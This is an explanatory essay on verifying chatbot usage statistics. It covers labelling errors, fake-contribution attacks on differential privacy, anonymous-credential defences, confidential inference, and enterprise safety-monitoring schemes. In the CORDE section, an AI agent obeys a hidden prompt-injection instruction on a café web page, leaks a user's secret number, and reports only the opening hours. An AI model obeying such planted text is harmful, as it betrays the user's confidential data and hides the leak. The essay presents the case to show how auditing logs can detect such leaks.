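The pilot produced several examples of how labels go wrong. If researchers ask Claude for a judgement about every conversation, it makes one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is a stationary activity. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, every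 conversation will seem to have a problem. Anthropic removed the results of the Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

The descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm. The instructions for naming groups slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps find misuse but distorts a survey. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

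Researchers have trouble noticing such errors because they can't read the conversations. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the labels with the text. But Anthropic reports that the conversations in WildChat have more casual and creative purposes, and that some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

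The published accuracy figures cover only how well the system identifies what conversations are about. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 test conversations on 20 known topics, and the system assigned 94% of them to the right topic. For a similar set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. In a manual check of real conversations, about 3% didn't clearly belong in their group. In the original paper, Tamkin and colleagues did not test the system's accuracy on questions about users' feelings or Claude's behaviour, both of which the Oxford team studied.

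Real conversations are also messier than the synthetic ones. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Insights puts each in only one group. If Anna asks about her medicine and then about a birthday present, her conversation may count as shopping. Running the analysis twice on the same data gives different groups, so a small change in a group's size from one month to the next may not reflect a change in what people use the chatbot for. Anthropic advises researchers to measure how common something is with multiple-choice questions, and to use the free-text groups only to understand what each category contains.

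METR's study relies on Claude's estimates of how long a task would take a programmer without AI. To check estimates of this kind, METR compared some with actual times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This supports comparisons between tasks, but the estimates could still all be too high.

### How 1% becomes 2.9%

Even a fairly accurate model can badly miscount conversations about a rare topic. Suppose 1% of 250,000 conversations are about epilepsy, and the model recognises 95% of these (its sensitivity) but wrongly labels 2% of the others as epilepsy (its false positive rate).

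| | Conversations | Labelled as epilepsy |
|---|---|---|
| About epilepsy | 2,500 | 2,375 |
| About something else | 247,500 | 4,950 |
| Total | 250,000 | 7,325 |

The service would report a rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true one, and two-thirds of the conversations it counted would be unrelated to epilepsy. Trends would be wrong too. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the reported rate would rise only to 3.9%.

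This error of 4,825 conversations is far larger than the others. Random sampling would typically move the reported count by about 84, and noise at ε = 1 by 1.4. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error as a share of the total, but the reported rate would stay at 2.9%.

Planted chats can distort the count as well, but labelling errors occur even when every user is honest.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of a week's sample of 250,000 conversations were about elections or voting. In about 0.01% of the sample, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, or at most about five conversations.

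The false positive rate for the voting question must have been about 0.01% or lower. If it had been 2%, the reported rate would have been at least 2%. But even at 0.005%, half of the reported cases would have been mistakes. The figures support Anthropic's conclusion that such requests are rare, but they can't show whether one rare category is really five times as common as another.

If the service knows the model's error rates, it can correct the total:

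true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the epilepsy example, this gives (2.93% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) = 1%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the service believed that rate was 1.5%, it would calculate a true rate of 1.5%, and if it believed the false positive rate was 2.5%, it would calculate 0.5%.

To measure a false positive rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, someone would have to read about 3,000 conversations that are not about epilepsy and check their labels. The conversations would have to come from the same service, since error rates on a public collection such as WildChat may differ. The service could ask users to volunteer their conversations, but people who discuss their health may be less willing to, and the model is most likely to mislabel conversations about health.

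## Fake, false and missing contributions

Even if a language model labelled every conversation correctly, the total would still depend on who supplied the conversations. Proofs and attestations start from whatever contributions arrive, so they are just as valid for a batch from one person with a million accounts as for a batch from a million people.

### One real user among 99 fakes

A minimum batch size of 100 doesn't prevent a Sybil attack. If the service puts Anna's contribution in a batch with 99 fake contributions of 0, the total is her answer, even though all 100 contributions are valid and the servers have added them correctly.

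The operator may not need fake accounts. *DAP* (Geoghegan, 2026), the October version of the protocol's draft, describes a setting in which the leader decides which reports form a batch. A dishonest leader could fill the batch with reports from a single phone.

Fakes can also expose Anna through other statistics, such as the 83rd percentile that Google's system uses to limit the number of topics per upload. Cheu and colleagues describe what could happen if that percentile had no noise. Suppose the operator knows that Anna's upload belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing", and mixes it with 82 fakes that belong only to "normal" and 17 that belong to both.

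| Anna's upload | Uploads with one topic | Uploads with two topics | 83rd of the 100 values, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" only | 83 | 17 | 1 |
| Both topics | 82 | 18 | 2 |

The exact percentile reveals Anna's category. Keeping the percentile secret doesn't solve this, because the noise is proportional to the limit. The operator can subtract its fakes' contributions from the published counts and see how large the noise was. At ε = 1, a noise value of 6 is about ten times as likely with a limit of 2 as with a limit of 1.

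With noise added to the percentile, the limit can be 1 or 2 in either case. Fakes don't weaken this protection, because differential privacy already allows for an attacker who knows every contribution except Anna's, whether the attacker found out the other 99 or invented them.

A minimum group size doesn't have this property, because fake users count toward it as well as real ones. Cheu and colleagues plan to offer one, but consider it suitable only for customers who trust whoever runs the servers.

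### When the fakes are supposed to add the noise

In some designs each phone adds a small share of the noise, and only the sum of the shares is large enough to protect anyone. If 500 phones together produce a typical error of 1.4, each phone's share has a typical size of only 0.06. If 499 of the phones are fake and send 0 without noise, the server might get a total of 1.05, which almost certainly means that Anna sent a 1.

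*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) shows how a server can use this weakness to attack federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on their own data and upload only changes to the model. In the experiments, the server grouped one real user with fake users and sent out a model altered so that the real user's changes would contain copies of the training data. The researchers recovered images and text despite secure aggregation and the shared noise.

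The attack requires a server that can add fake devices and choose who takes part in each round. This is realistic, since Google researchers once added 189 fake devices to Gboard's live training system for a research project. Boenisch and colleagues also point out that two or three employees can often approve a change to a company's code, so a small group might carry out the attack without the company knowing.

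Someone other than the contributors therefore has to add the noise. Geoghegan suggests that both DAP servers add noise independently, so that users are protected even if only one of them is honest.

### Ten thousand false answers

Fake contributions can also make the total wrong, because a contribution can pass the validity check and still be false. Geoghegan gives the example of a survey that accepts heights from 80 to 250 cm. The survey rejects a height of 400 cm, but one person can still submit many false heights within the range.

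Fake accounts can exaggerate a rare condition much more easily than they can hide it. In the epilepsy count, 12,000 of a million real users asked about the condition. If a drug maker adds 10,000 accounts that all send a 1, the total rises to 22,000 and the rate from 1.2% to 2.2%. If those accounts all send a 0 instead, the total stays at 12,000 and the rate falls only to 1.19%.

Campaigns to copy Claude's abilities show that a well-funded group could create tens of thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts across three campaigns, and one network that ran more than 20,000 at once.

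Fake contributions distort the totals more when every device adds its own noise, because the server's correction for random answers also magnifies false ones. The table shows the expected totals at ε = 1.

| What the 10,000 fakes do | Noise on the total | Noise on every device |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a 1 but otherwise follow the protocol | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Always send "yes" | 22,000 | 27,800 |
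| Always send "no" | 12,000 | 6,200 |

With noise on every device, fakes can thus hide a rare condition as well as exaggerate it.

The problem gets worse with more categories. In RAPPOR, a method Google has used to collect usage data, each device sends a separately randomised yes or no for every category. With 1,000 conditions and ε = 1, an honest device's report contains about 378 yeses. The server adds 2.54 to a condition's count for each yes and subtracts 1.54 for each no. A dishonest device can choose which 378 conditions to mark yes, and its report will look normal. If 10,000 dishonest devices choose the same 378 conditions, they add about 25,400 to each condition's count. The noise from a million honest devices would typically change each count by only about 2,000.

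*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that better methods can reduce this problem but not remove it. If 1% of users lie about their data but otherwise follow the protocol, they can shift the results by about 1%. If they choose their messages freely, they can shift the results by about √d/ε times as much, where d is the number of categories. With 1,000 conditions and ε = 1, the factor is about 32, so roughly 3% of users could make the histogram worthless. These figures leave out constants and a logarithmic factor. The proof covers methods in which each device sends its message without further interaction.

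A device that proves it randomised its answer correctly can still look at the result and decide not to send it. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* calls this selective dropout. In the yes/no count, 10,000 fakes that claim a 1 and withhold every "no" would raise the total to about 23,600, which is less distorted than 27,800 but more distorted than the total an ordinary lie would produce.

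Proofs help more when there are many categories. For RAPPOR and two related methods, they reduce the possible error from fakes by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of categories. In the two methods the researchers implemented, proofs take less than half a second per device on average. An earlier system, Verity, prevents selective dropout by hiding the result from the device, but the device and the server each needed over 20 minutes of computing in a yes/no test. If a company can't change its app, the server can look for reports that resemble each other too closely, though this limits the damage less than proofs do.

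### Checking who sent a contribution

One way to stop false answers is to accept only data that a trusted source has signed. For example, a smart meter could sign its reading, and the household could prove in zero knowledge that its contribution matches the signed number. Bontekoe and colleagues have designed protocols for such data. For a chatbot, the obvious signer is the company, but it would have to know that Anna asked about epilepsy to sign her answer.

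Other defences limit how many answers one person can send, without checking the answers themselves. In Privacy Pass, an issuer checks that Anna has an account or a genuine phone, then gives her a token that the issuer can't recognise later. One version uses blind signatures. In a small example, arithmetic wraps round at 33, and only the issuer knows that raising a number to the seventh power undoes cubing it.

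1. Anna's phone picks the token 2 and a random number, 5. It computes 2 × 5³ = 250, which wraps to 19, and sends only the 19.
2. The issuer raises 19 to the seventh power and returns the result, which wraps to 13.
3. The phone divides 13 by 5 and gets 29, because 5 × 29 = 145, which wraps to 13.

Anyone can check that 29³ wraps to 2, so 29 is a valid signature on the token. The issuer saw only 19 and 13, so it can't connect the token to Anna.

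The phone includes the signed token in its report, and the servers reject a second report with the same token. According to an IETF draft, such one-use tokens are already widely used, including with DAP.

A token shows only that its holder passed the issuer's check. In *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC*, Yun (2026) explains that servers can't use these tokens to limit a particular client, because the protocol doesn't link repeated requests for tokens. To limit Anna to one report per week, the issuer has to recognise her when she asks for a token, for example by her account.

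A reusable credential would avoid these repeated requests. Popa, Blumberg and colleagues built such a system for traffic data in *Privacy and Accountability for Location-based Aggregate Statistics*. Drivers identified themselves once, when they joined, and then proved anonymously with each upload that they were within their quota. The IETF was developing a general credential that users could obtain once and show a limited number of times. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026) records that the working group stopped in July 2026 because it had no attractive version that would protect users' anonymity against quantum computers.

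With device attestation, a phone's hardware signs a statement that the app is genuine. This stops people from sending false values with a modified app, but they can still type questions about epilepsy into the genuine one.

Anonymous submissions make it harder to enforce rules about one user's data. Suppose each user lists the medical conditions they asked about, and a shuffler mixes everyone's entries before they reach the server. The server can't tell whether one person entered epilepsy five times. *Conan*, by Zhou, Fanti and Shi, describes how users can prove that their lists contain no duplicates.

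In a small example, each condition has a number. Anna enters 3 and 5, Ben enters 5 and 8, and the server receives 3, 5, 5 and 8 in random order. Both users commit to their lists, and the server picks a random number, say 10. Anna subtracts each of her entries from 10 and multiplies the results, which gives 7 × 5 = 35. Ben gets 5 × 2 = 10. Both prove in zero knowledge that they used the lists they committed to, and that these contain no duplicates. The server multiplies Anna's and Ben's products and gets 35 × 10 = 350. It gets the same number from the entries it received, because 7 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 350. If someone had committed to a different list from the one they sent, the two totals would almost certainly differ.

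The server could work out from the 35 that Anna entered 3 and 5, so Conan hides each user's product with random decoy terms. In tests, each user had to send at most 2.6 KB of extra data and usually needed 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of computing. If the check fails, the basic version can't identify who cheated. An extension can, but it requires each user to send another 1 MB and compute for another 4.6 seconds. Neither version stops someone with ten accounts from sending ten valid lists.

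| Defence | What it reveals about the user | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed inputs | The signer has to know the answer | People whose data nobody can sign |
| One-use tokens | The issuer sees the account or device it checks | People without an accepted account or device |
| Device attestation | Details of the device, and possibly its identity | People with old or modified phones |
| Compliance proofs | The hidden entries follow the rule | People who can't stay online for three rounds of messages |

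DAP doesn't require any of these checks. Geoghegan notes that a widely distributed app without logins has no obvious way to authenticate its users. If the service issues the tokens, they offer little protection against the service itself, because it can give 99 to fake users of its own. Protecting Anna from that attack requires an independent issuer or enough noise.

### The same person every week

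The service can also isolate Anna's contribution by taking the difference between the exact totals before and after she deletes her account. DAP's rule that each report counts only once doesn't prevent this, because her phone sends a new report every week.

With noise at ε = 1 on both totals, the difference between them has a typical error of 2, which hides one person fairly well. But suppose the service publishes every week how many current users have ever asked about epilepsy, so that Anna's 1 is part of every total. Someone who knows everyone else's answers can subtract them from each total and average the results over a year. This reduces the typical error from 1.4 to 0.2 and makes Anna's 1 easy to see.

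If the weekly epsilons are simply added, a year of weekly results has a total epsilon of 52, which allows Anna's data to change the probability of those results by a factor of about 4 × 10²².

To protect a whole year of Anna's data at ε = 1, the service could give each week an epsilon of 1/52. The typical error of each count would rise to about 74, which is 0.6% of a count of 12,000 but about a quarter of a count of 300. A service that adds noise only to the total can therefore protect users for a full year with little loss of accuracy if it publishes a single count of a common topic.

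If the privacy unit is one upload and Anna's phone uploads three times a week, the limit for the year rises from 52 to 156. Barnes and colleagues write that systems aiming for differential privacy must limit how much each party contributes, within a batch and across batches. But a server can't enforce a limit on contributions if it can't tell which reports come from the same person.

Google plans to solve this with the encrypted ID that lets its TEEs group a user's uploads. Cheu and colleagues give the example of phones that delete their data after two days when the privacy unit is a week. Such a phone has to upload several times in each unit, so its ID must stay the same for at least a week. If the ID belongs to a device and not an account, Anna's phone and tablet will still count as two users.

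### People missing from the total

Google's Recorder analyses transcripts only from people who have turned on a setting, and they may differ from other users. Suppose 40% of the users who never asked about epilepsy share their data, but only 20% of the 12,000 who did. The service then receives 2,400 ones among 397,600 contributions. The measured rate is 0.6%, half the true rate, even though every proof about the total is valid.

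Collecting data for longer doesn't help if the same people keep refusing. To correct the figure, the service would need to know how many of the people who refused had asked about epilepsy. Without assumptions about those people, it can conclude only that the true rate is between 0.24% and 60%.

Popa and colleagues let users opt out of any statistic they consider too revealing. This gives users more control, but the most sensitive statistics probably lose the most data.

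Some contributions get lost by accident. DAP doesn't require phones to retry a failed upload, and the servers reject any report that arrives after they have released the total for its time period. Geoghegan points out that the protocol can still produce a total when individual uploads fail. But people with old phones or poor connections probably lose more reports than others, so the total may under-represent them.

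Phones should send a report even when the answer is 0. If a phone sends one only after its user asks about epilepsy, the report itself reveals that the user asked. Geoghegan suggests sending reports at regular intervals whatever the answer. This also makes missing data easier to notice, because the servers can compare the number of reports with the number of active phones.

The service usually writes the app, which determines what counts as a question about epilepsy and whether to send a 0 or a 1. A company that wants to understate medical use could make the app send a 0 for one in ten of the users who asked about epilepsy. The total would fall from 12,000 to 10,800, and every contribution would still have a valid proof. The app could also send Anna's full question to an ordinary server alongside her private report.

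Open code lets outsiders look for such behaviour. Google uses reproducible builds and a public log of releases for its server programs. The same measures can limit such behaviour in apps by making it harder to secretly give Anna a different version. Google also sends phones a query that determines what they upload, but the log entries that Cheu and colleagues describe cover only the server software and the access policies.

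Other apps may also take instructions from remote settings, so a company can change what an app sends without releasing a new version. The company could log those settings too. Outsiders can test the app by asking it known questions and inspecting the contribution before the app encrypts it, although a dishonest app might recognise the test accounts. DAP allows an app to show users what it will measure and ask for their consent, but the same company usually writes that screen. If the company's servers create a chatbot's contributions, users have no app code to inspect for that step.

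## Where an AI service could use verified statistics

How much a private count protects Anna depends on where the AI model runs, because the company that runs it may already have her question.

| Where the model runs | What the company can read | What private statistics change | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Anna's phone | Only what the phone reports | The company gets totals instead of individual reports | Almost nothing on the company's servers |
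| In an attested TEE | Nothing, if the hardware is secure | The company gets totals where it would otherwise get no information | The whole chat, if someone breaks into the TEE |
| On ordinary servers | Everything | Analysts no longer need stored chats to count topics | The stored chats |

Features that run on the phone, such as Google's sensitive content warnings, are the best fit for secret sharing and secure aggregation. The phone has already computed the result, so it only has to send a number, and no server holds a copy of the text. Sending that number is still a little riskier for Anna than sending nothing.

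### Chat inside a TEE

In confidential inference, Anna's phone encrypts her question so that only an attested TEE can read it, and a model inside the TEE answers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft service of this kind and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the provider can't read the chats, it would need another way to count their topics. It could add a program to the TEE that labels each chat and releases only noisy totals, as Google does for Recorder. Anna's phone would then have to check both the counting program and the chat program, because both handle her text.

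These services are also starting to store data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces persistent memory for Google's confidential AI service. If a TEE keeps chats after they end, an attacker who breaks in may get months of Anna's history instead of only the chats in progress.

Some designs do only part of the work inside the TEE. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, which leaves the heaviest computing to ordinary graphics chips. Most of that computing is multiplying numbers that represent the text by the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TEE adds a random mask to the text's numbers before sending them out, then removes the mask's effect from the result. If the text's number is 4, the mask 10 and the weight 3, the chip receives 14 and returns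 42, and the TEE subtracts 30 (10 × 3) to get 12. In tests, known attacks could reconstruct over 97.5% of the text without the masks and 1.34% with them.

But the published formula has a weakness. The TEE builds every mask from a few public rows of numbers, which the chip has already multiplied by the weights. There are fewer rows than numbers in each row, which stops the TEE from working out the weights but also means the masks can't hide everything. Suppose the only public row is (1, 2) and the text's numbers are (4, 7). With a secret multiplier of 10, the mask is (10, 20) and the chip receives (14, 27). The operator doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which cancels any multiple of (1, 2), and gets 1. The real numbers give the same result, because 2 × 4 − 7 = 1. In the model's first layer, the operator could compare such results with those for every word in the vocabulary.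 The 1.34% may therefore reflect which attacks Huang and colleagues tried more than how well the masks protect the text.

### Ordinary cloud chat

Even with a private statistics pipeline, an ordinary chatbot's provider receives Anna's question and often stores it so that she can return to the conversation. The pipeline removes one reason to keep the text, because analysts no longer need it to count topics. If the company keeps it for her chat history, safety checks or training, a hacker can still steal it, a court can order the company to hand it over, and staff may be able to read it.

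Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, which requires the provider to discard prompts and answers after processing them. Customers can't see whether the provider does this. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenRouter Pulls Zero Data Retention From 125 AI Endpoints*, reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI providers, dropped three providers and stopped treating 125 endpoints (connections to particular models) as eligible for zero retention.

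In ordinary cloud chat, verified statistics are therefore more useful for showing that the company's figures are true than for hiding anything from the company.

### Checking a figure about suicidal users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, but outsiders had no way to check the estimates.

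| What an outsider needs | What could otherwise go wrong | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed population | The company picks a favourable week or leaves out some accounts | Commitments and public logs, but apparently no AI company publishes them for its chats |
| A committed classifier | The company tries several and reports the result it likes | Ordinary commitments would be enough, but OpenAI's figures came without one |
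| Proof of the run | The company changes the results | Attestation, which Google uses for Recorder but which doesn't cover OpenAI's figures |
| An error rate | The classifier is wrong too often | Review by clinicians, who need access to private chats |
| Correct noise | The company blames the noise for a false total | Working research code |

To fix the population, OpenAI would first have to define a user, because people can have two accounts and some may use ChatGPT without one. OpenAI would then commit to the week's conversations before classifying any of them. If it classified only a sample, it would have to choose the sample with random numbers it couldn't control.

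The classifier also has to be fixed in advance, including the score above which it flags someone. Otherwise, if 0.15% of users score above 0.8 and 0.3% score above 0.6, the company could defend either cutoff and choose one after seeing the results. It may not want to publish the classifier, because people could learn to avoid being flagged, but it could publish a commitment to it instead.

The classifier's error rate is the hardest part, because small mistakes add up when users are counted over a week. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 ordinary conversations, and each user has 20 conversations a week. If the mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 0.2% of users, which is more than OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning.

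To measure a false positive rate of 0.05% of users to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would have to read a week of conversations from about 190,000 randomly chosen users. Checking the flagged cases takes much less reading. If clinicians read 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and agree with the classifier on 600, the estimate falls from 1.2 million to about 720,000, give or take 40,000. But this doesn't show how many people the classifier missed. If it missed 400,000, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include only about five of them.

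Noise hardly matters for this figure. At ε = 1, the noise would typically change a count of 1.2 million by 1.4, while rounding to 0.15% can hide a difference of 40,000 people in either direction. Noise matters more if the company also publishes the figure for small groups, such as teenagers in one town.

Current outside research is far from this kind of verification. Anthropic published the exact results that the three outside teams received from Anthropic Insights, so anyone can repeat the teams' analysis. But outsiders can't check whether those results match the conversations, which stayed on Anthropic's servers.

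### Why safety monitoring needs more than totals

A company can't use a verified total of 1.2 million to work out which user to show a crisis line, or which account to suspend for planning a cyberattack. Differential privacy is designed to prevent singling out users in this way. Suppose a monitoring system flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. If its list of flagged accounts were differentially private at ε = 1 for each user, the probability of flagging an attacker's account would be at most e × 0.1%, or 0.27%. Catching 90% of attackers with the same rate of false alarms would require an ε of at least 6.8.

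AI services may also keep text for monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack. A system that discards each conversation before reading the next can't connect them.

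Totals can still help outsiders to judge the monitoring. For example, a company could publish a verified count of suspended accounts and successful appeals.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its alternative

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. The rule doesn't affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations. One reason Anthropic gives is that attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work.

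By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get records of access. These records help them notice if someone at Anthropic reads their data, but they have to trust Anthropic to record every access.

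Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative, EFS, in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of these logs for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or work on biological weapons, and send any alerts to the customer. Anthropic's staff don't need to review them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Expands Availability of AI Safety Monitoring With Zero Data Retention* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta in November.

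A customer can check its own storage and key records to see when Anthropic's systems read the logs, and it can withdraw the keys. But the systems have to decrypt the text to analyse it, and the announcement doesn't describe any way to check what else they do with it. It also doesn't explain what happens if the customer itself is misusing Claude, in which case the alert would go to the attacker. EFS seems better suited to catching a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password.

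### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has taken a similar approach but receives part of each alert. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the August preview of Private Safety Processing, in which the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity.

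OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal can investigate the alert in its own records and choose whether to show OpenAI the text. The one exception to OpenAI's promise not to keep content is for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI retains these so that people can review them and it can report them as the law requires.

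The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim that nobody at the company reads the conversations until it published the technical details. OpenAI then published its white paper on 22 September. According to Shiina and colleagues, the system can release only predefined signals of limited size in each review, but repeated reviews could together reveal more, and this problem remains unsolved.

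Suppose each review of a text returns either "no alert" or one of ten types of activity with one of three levels of severity. That makes 31 possible results, so each review can reveal up to about 5 bits of information. A thousand reviews of the same text could reveal up to about 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 characters. A genuine safety check would reveal much less, but someone who could choose what the reviews look for might use them to extract the text piece by piece. A customer would therefore need to know which checks ran and how often.

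Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can provide stronger guarantees than company policy alone. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. An urgent update, for example, may leave outsiders little time to inspect the new code before it starts reading users' text.

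### Logging every disclosure with CORDE

CORDE, a system proposed by Shiina and colleagues, instead lets data leave a TEE, but only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read.

Suppose an AI agent in a TEE needs to search the web for Anna. It first sends the search query to a ledger, which runs in a separate TEE, and runs the search only after the ledger confirms that it has saved the entry. The ledger numbers Anna's entries and signs the latest number when she asks for her records. If it signs 12 and she receives 11 entries, she knows that one is missing. To prevent the provider from showing her a different ledger from the one the agent uses, her device checks the ledger's public key before she submits any data and again when she retrieves her records.

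In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and told it not to share the number. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent obeyed. Its answer mentioned only the opening hours, but the log contained the full request, including the number.

CORDE let the user discover this leak, though it didn't prevent it. The provider could then use a second agent to investigate inside the TEE and report the cause without revealing the number.

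The logging increased the average duration of 723 test tasks by only 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Running the language model took most of each task's time, so the percentage would be higher with a faster model. For a 15-second task with as many requests, logging would add about 5%.

CORDE relies on secure TEE hardware and doesn't cover side channels. Users or auditors also have to review its code. A provider could hide information in an innocent-looking entry, but the entry would remain available for later inspection. If too many of the ledger's machines fail at once, users can lose access to their records.

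Shiina and colleagues don't consider combining several users' data, so CORDE doesn't cover statistics. An extension could log each contribution to a count, which would give Anna a record that her conversation counted as a 1. She would still need proof that the published total included it.

| Scheme | Where the text is | What the provider's staff can see | What a customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
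| Anthropic's 30-day rule | On Anthropic's or a cloud partner's servers | Flagged text, through approved reviewers | Access records, for eligible customers |
| EFS | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this | No text by default | Alerts, and its own storage and key records |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | The type and severity of an alert | Full alerts, and its own storage records |
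| CORDE | In a TEE | Whatever the service sends to the provider and logs | The contents, recipient and reason for every disclosure |

Private Safety Processing and EFS are for business customers. ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro users don't get zero retention, according to Axios, so these schemes don't protect Anna if she asks about epilepsy from a personal account.

### Whether the law treats the data as personal

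The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so it matters whether shares, encrypted uploads and totals count as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on this question in July 2026. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 30 October.

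According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. This depends on whether the organisation could identify someone by means it is reasonably likely to use, including with help from others. For the data to be anonymous, the risk of identification must be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero.

A secret share is random on its own, but the EDPB also considers information and methods spread across several organisations if those organisations are likely to combine them. A contract that forbids the two operators from pooling their shares isn't enough, because the EDPB treats contracts only as a supplement to technical protection. It also warns against relying on an organisation's lack of motivation. The operators can argue that the EDPB generally assumes people obey the law, and that secretly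 pooling shares would probably break it.

When one operator works on behalf of the other, the data count as personal if they are personal for the organisation in charge. An operator that only follows instructions therefore can't treat its shares as anonymous just because it can't read them.

The same reasoning applies to encrypted uploads. They are probably personal data for a company that can have them decrypted, but may be anonymous for a storage firm that acts independently and has no realistic way to get the key. For a company that runs a TEE, the answer depends largely on how hard it would be to break the hardware or change the software.

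Noisy totals have a better chance of counting as anonymous than exact ones. The EDPB suggests testing whether someone could draw the same conclusion about a person from results that leave out that person's data. The definition of differential privacy uses a similar comparison. A single count at ε = 1 would probably pass the test. Passing would be harder to argue at ε = 14, or for exact totals published before and after Anna deletes her account.

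Even if the total is anonymous, the company needs a legal basis for the processing that produces it. For health data, such as questions about epilepsy, it also needs one of the GDPR's special exemptions. Cryptography therefore doesn't by itself make it lawful to collect contributions, and noyb objected to the Firefox feature on this ground.

### Who would pay for proof

The new monitoring schemes exist because large customers asked for them. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 of them, including major banks. It doesn't charge for the service, but customers who store the logs themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that the customer has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

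Published statistics have no comparable buyer. Researchers, regulators and users would benefit most from a verified suicide figure, but OpenAI would have to pay for the proof and might have to publish a less flattering number. Honest companies could gain credibility, but only if readers started to distrust figures without proof.

Outside organisations could do the checking. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure room on its premises. OpenAI could ask such a group to rerun the classifier and review a sample of flagged conversations. This would be cheaper than proving everything cryptographically, but the public would have to trust the group, and the group would have to read some private conversations or rely on clinicians who do.

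No law appears to require a chatbot company to prove its published user figures in any of these ways. Laws against misleading consumers or investors can punish a company for a false figure, but only after someone discovers it. In its draft, the EDPB expects companies to document how they made data anonymous and how they tested the result, but this covers privacy, not whether the total is right. In their announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers control over their stored text, but don't commit to proving their public statistics. A bank could ask for such a commitment in its next contract, though it would have little reason to pay for proof of a figure about other people's conversations.
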